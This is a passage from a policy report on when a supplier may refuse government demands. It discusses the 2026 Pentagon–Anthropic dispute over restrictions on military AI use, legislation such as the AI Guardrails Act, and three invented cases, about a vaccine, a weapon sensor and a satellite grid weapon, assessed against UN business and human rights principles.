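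Existing law covers only small parts of this dispute. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not weaken the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. On surveillance, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying many records that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not take it up.

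The 2026 dispute led to a bill that addressed the two restrictions much more directly. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would bar the department from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, or using AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Other members of Congress focused on the penalty. In *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth's Designation of Anthropic* (2026), a statement from his office, Senator Mark R. Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, called the administration's conduct "dangerous, punitive overreach".

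Legislation would be slower and cruder than a contract. Model reliability changes within months, so a standard for autonomous weapons written into law in 2026 might soon be too strict or too lax. Congress could instead require independent testing before the department relies on a system to select targets, and base the decision on the results. Secret programmes would remain difficult to police, though a congressional committee with security clearances can at least demand documents, which a supplier cannot do.

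Congress might also set looser limits than a company wants. Anthropic could still decline to sell, because a law that permits a use does not require anyone to supply the technology for it. But it could no longer claim to be filling a gap Congress had overlooked, and the department would have a much better reason to reject its terms.

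## Applying the questions to a case

The seven questions for judging a refusal are this report's own synthesis of the legal and moral arguments. No court or regulator applies them as a set, and they do not add up to a score. The three cases below, including their numbers, are invented. This makes the questions easier to follow, because one fact can change while the others stay fixed.

### A vaccine with one supplier

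During an epidemic, one company makes the only vaccine and produces 10 million doses a month. A rival will match that output in three months. Every 2,000 doses prevent one death. The company refuses to release any doses without an indemnity, because it expects one dose in 100,000 to lead to a claim of $1 million. No statute shields it from these claims, as the American law of 2005 would.

The company doesn't dispute that the government decides whom to vaccinate, so its only decision is whether to sell. It has a strong duty to rescue, because selling would cost it little if someone else paid the claims. In the United States, the government could place a rated order for the finished doses. Overriding the patent would not help, since no one else can make the vaccine sooner. The use is lawful. The company's reason for refusing is financial, and the government can test it quickly by offering the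 indemnity.

Over three months the company would withhold 30 million doses, and at one death per 2,000 doses withheld, 15,000 people would die. Supplying those doses would lead to 300 claims, so the indemnity would cost the government $300 million, or $20,000 for each life saved. Even a government willing to pay only $1 million to prevent a death should accept, because the indemnity would be worthwhile until the claims cost fifty times as much.

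The indemnity only determines who pays, because the vaccine injures the same 300 people either way. The government is better able to bear the risk. If claims ran at ten times the expected rate, the $3 billion bill could bankrupt the company, but the government would still pay only $200,000 per life saved.

The government could compel supply instead. Suppose the company contests the order and the first doses leave the factory two weeks late. The table compares the three outcomes, then repeats the comparison for a rival that is only two weeks away.

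| Response | Rival three months away | Rival two weeks away |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses throughout | 15,000 deaths; no claims | 2,500 deaths; no claims |
| The government grants the indemnity at once | No deaths from withholding; $300 million in claims | No deaths from withholding; $50 million in claims |
| The government compels supply, with two weeks' delay | 2,500 deaths; $250 million in claims | 2,500 deaths; no claims |

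If the rival is three months from starting deliveries, even a slow order saves 12,500 people, but it doesn't settle who pays the $250 million. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act might shield an American company from liability, in which case the injured would need compensation from another source. If the rival is two weeks away, the slow order achieves nothing, because it takes effect on the day the rival starts deliveries. The indemnity is still worth granting, at the same $20,000 per life. An emergency order that gave the company only hours to respond could also work, if the company obeyed it.

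The company can't threaten the state by refusing to sell, but it can demand a very high price. A government that values each life at $1 million might pay up to $15 billion for three months' supply, or up to $2.5 billion if the rival is two weeks away. A use restriction would not help, because the company has no objection to how anyone will use the vaccine.

The company may therefore ask for an indemnity, but it should ship doses at once under a temporary promise of one and settle the details later. Each day of delay would lead to about 167 deaths, and a delay as long as the eleven weeks between the manufacturer's ultimatum and the swine flu law in 1976 would lead to nearly 13,000. These totals assume that doses released late save nobody, so they are somewhat too high if the company keeps filling vials during the dispute. The government shares the blame for the deaths if it refuses any indemnity,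 but it is justified in compelling supply if the company rejects a fair one.

### A weapon part that a competitor can supply

A company makes a height sensor for crop-spraying drones. Its country's army wants 2,000 a month for cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bombs. Some of these bombs don't explode when they land, and they injure civilians long afterwards. Many countries have banned the weapons by treaty, but this country's legislature debated the treaty and decided not to join. The company refuses to supply the sensors, and a competitor can start deliveries in six weeks.

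Elected leaders should decide whether the army uses cluster munitions, but the company should normally be free to decide whether to help. A rated order would probably bind the company, because it already sells the sensor as an ordinary product. The use is lawful. The company seems sincere, since it published its rule against supplying these weapons three years ago and has since turned down a foreign army. Refusing gives it no power over the state. It is willing to sell the army the same sensor for other uses, so it has limited its objection as far as it can.

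Six weeks without deliveries leaves the army 3,000 sensors short. If the competitor can make 3,000 a month, which is 1,000 more than the army needs, it clears the shortage in three more months. The army would then have, four and a half months after the refusal, as many sensors as if the firm had kept selling.

The company has still kept out of something it thinks wrong, which is what the argument from conscience is meant to protect. It has also told the public that a knowledgeable supplier objects to the weapon, which might reopen the debate over the treaty. If there is fighting during the shortage, the delay may spare some civilians or lead to the deaths of some soldiers. But the company hasn't prevented the army from getting the munitions or changed the law. It also can't claim that its refusal protects civilians without harming the army. The refusal may do some of both during the shortage,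 and it has almost no effect afterwards.

Sellers often excuse a sale by saying that a competitor would make it anyway. The philosopher James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), and he replies that the seller has to know how much the other suppliers can deliver, when and at what price. Suppose the army has $24 million a year for sensors, which the firm sells at $1,000 each. If the firm refuses to sell, the competitor has no one left to undercut it and charges $1,200. The army then gets 20,000 sensors a year instead of 24,000, so the refusal has a lasting effect.

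Christensen also argues that offering weapons to an oppressive regime insults its victims by suggesting that the seller gives their interests little weight. Another supplier's offer adds to this harm instead of replacing it. The argument is weaker when the buyer is a democracy's army, and Christensen accepts that the insult alone does not settle whether a sale is wrong. But the insult still gives the sensor company a reason not to bid, even when its bid would not change the number of weapons.

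This refusal should stand, and the government should buy from the competitor. If the six weeks matter, the government can issue a rated order. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post about the 2026 dispute, says that a company facing a lawful order should either obey it or disobey and accept the punishment. That seems right here, because the weapon is contested but its use is not plainly criminal.

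### A company that alone holds a decisive weapon

A company runs satellites that beam solar power to remote towns. Its engineers discover that a new focusing unit would let the beams burn out any country's electricity grid within an hour. Nobody else is within ten years of building one. The elected government asks for the unit, and the company refuses because it fears the government would use it against cities.

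The government and legislature should decide whether the country has such a weapon. Existing law would help them little, since the company has never sold the unit and a rated order might not cover it. The laws of war restrict attacks on civilian power supplies, but no statute covers the device. The company's fear is reasonable but general, because it has no evidence of a planned attack. Nobody can say how much harm withholding the unit would do, since that depends on whether a war comes, but no other supplier could replace the company in time. The company could black out its own country's capital, which gives it power over the state even if it never does so. A use restriction would do little, because the government could break it within an hour.

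The questions "may it refuse?" and "may it keep the technology?" now have different answers. The company may decline to build or operate a weapon for the government, as DuPont could decline to make plutonium. But it should not remain the private owner of a device that can disable a country, however good its reasons for refusing.

Suppose that any holder has a 1% chance each year of misusing the device or losing it to a thief. With one holder, the chance of at least one disaster over twenty years is about 18%. If the government makes the company sell it a unit but lets the company keep its own, the chance rises to about 33% because there are now two holders. If the company hands over everything, the chance stays at about 18%. Forcing a sale to curb a company's power therefore increases the danger unless the company also gives up the device.

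These figures do not show that the government should hold the technology. If the government's yearly risk were 3%, the risk over twenty years would be about 46%, and it would be better to destroy the units and forbid anyone to make more. Either way, the legislature should pass a law that meets the four tests drawn from the 1946 Atomic Energy Act.

Different facts would change the first answer. If an enemy were months away from having the same weapon, the company's case for refusing would be much weaker. If officials were planning to burn out a city's power grid as a punishment, the company would have a duty to refuse. It still should not keep the device in either case.

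### What published tests would say

The best-known test for suppliers is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which create no new legal obligations. In 2022, *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods such as software and chemicals. The group said that a government's export approval does not replace the company's own check, because governments often approve sales for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

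For the sensor company, the UN principles lead to much the same answer as the seven questions. Under the principles, a company linked to a customer's harmful conduct should use any leverage it has to change that conduct. If it has none and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm this would do. The sensor company has almost no leverage, because a competitor is ready to replace it, and withdrawing from this one use leaves the army's other work unaffected.

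The principles are also useful in the vaccine case because their definition of a company's activities includes omissions. If a company cannot deal with every harm at once, it should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. This supports shipping the doses first and arguing about liability afterwards.

*Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, Van Ho's (2026) draft guide for investors, gives a more detailed test. A company is more responsible for a harm if it has power over the situation and could end its own involvement without anyone's help. In borderline cases, its responsibility also depends on how severe and predictable the harm is and what precautions the company has taken. Van Ho suggests contracts that make buyers pay heavily for misusing a weapon, which would strengthen use restrictions. Van Ho rejects the argument that others will sell anyway,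 because other people's wrongdoing is no reason to join in. This is a good answer to a seller looking for an excuse, but it doesn't show that refusing to sell protects anyone.

Van Ho also wants companies to act on credible accusations without waiting for proof. But a company should have better evidence when its refusal would do more harm. Van Ho's low threshold suits the sensor company, whose refusal causes only a temporary shortage for the army, but it would be far too low for the vaccine company, whose refusal could lead to 15,000 deaths.

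These tests give little guidance on when a state may compel or punish a supplier. Under the UN principles, companies should obey the law and, if it conflicts with human rights, respect those rights as far as they can. The principles do not address whether to defy an order. Van Ho makes an exception for companies under a compulsory order from their home state. The Krupp judgment shows that this exception is too generous if the order is plainly criminal.

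The philosopher Edmund Byrne gives more attention to a company's power over the state. In *Assessing Arms Makers' Corporate Social Responsibility* (2007), he judges American arms makers on environmental damage, social equity, profits and political power. Halpern and Snider (2012) criticise the paper as "more ideological essay than empirical analysis". Byrne's test also applies to a company as a whole, so it can't settle whether a particular refusal is right, since an arms maker with a dreadful record may still have a good reason to refuse one order.

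### How judgement goes wrong

A company may present a demand for money as a matter of conscience, and the simplest way to find out is to meet its stated objection first. Suppose the vaccine company says it cannot in conscience supply a government that plans to vaccinate soldiers before nurses. The government agrees to vaccinate nurses first, and the company then asks for another $40 a dose. Its expected claims come to only $10 a dose, so even a generous allowance for risk would not explain the demand. Over 30 million doses, the company would collect an extra $1.2 billion, four times the cost of the indemnity.

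Governments can claim an emergency without evidence. If an official says that the rival vaccine is three months away when it is two weeks away, the official overstates the harm from refusal sixfold. A slow order then appears to save 12,500 lives when it would save none. A company can make the opposite mistake by exaggerating how soon a rival will be ready. The rival's delivery date therefore matters more than almost any other number in the case, and someone independent of both sides should check it.

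A government's conduct is also evidence. In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth told the company that his department had many other vendors, which suggests that it could replace Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also noted that the government was still discussing collaboration on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. Those talks are hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

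Another mistake is to call a use lawful only because no law covers it yet. An official could truthfully say that no statute forbids the satellite weapon, but no legislature has considered it. By contrast, the legislature in the sensor case debated the cluster munitions treaty and decided to stay out. A company can therefore ask when lawmakers last considered the use. The UN principles expect companies to respect human rights "over and above" compliance with national law, so a company need not treat a gap in the law as a reason to sell. But it should not claim that the law supports its refusal. Alexander adds that a promise to keep to lawful uses gives a supplier little assurance if the uses are classified, because the supplier may be unable to mention them, let alone challenge them in court.

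People also tend to judge a refusal by whether they like the government, and American opinion on the Anthropic dispute divided sharply by party. Suppose that in the sensor case the government is right-wing, the company's owners are left-wing, and a left-wing reader admires the refusal. Then suppose instead that a left-wing government wants the same sensors for the same munitions, and right-wing owners refuse under the same three-year-old rule. The competitor is still six weeks away, the army is 3,000 sensors short, and the law has not changed. All seven answers are the same, so the refusal should stand again, and the government should buy elsewhere without punishing the company. A right-wing reader who wanted to punish the left-wing owners would have to accept the same punishment for the right-wing ones.

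Some facts about a government matter, such as whether it has ignored court rulings. If it has, its promise to respect a use restriction is less credible and its democratic authority is weaker. This must count equally against a government of either political party, and anyone who cites such conduct should be able to name the rulings.
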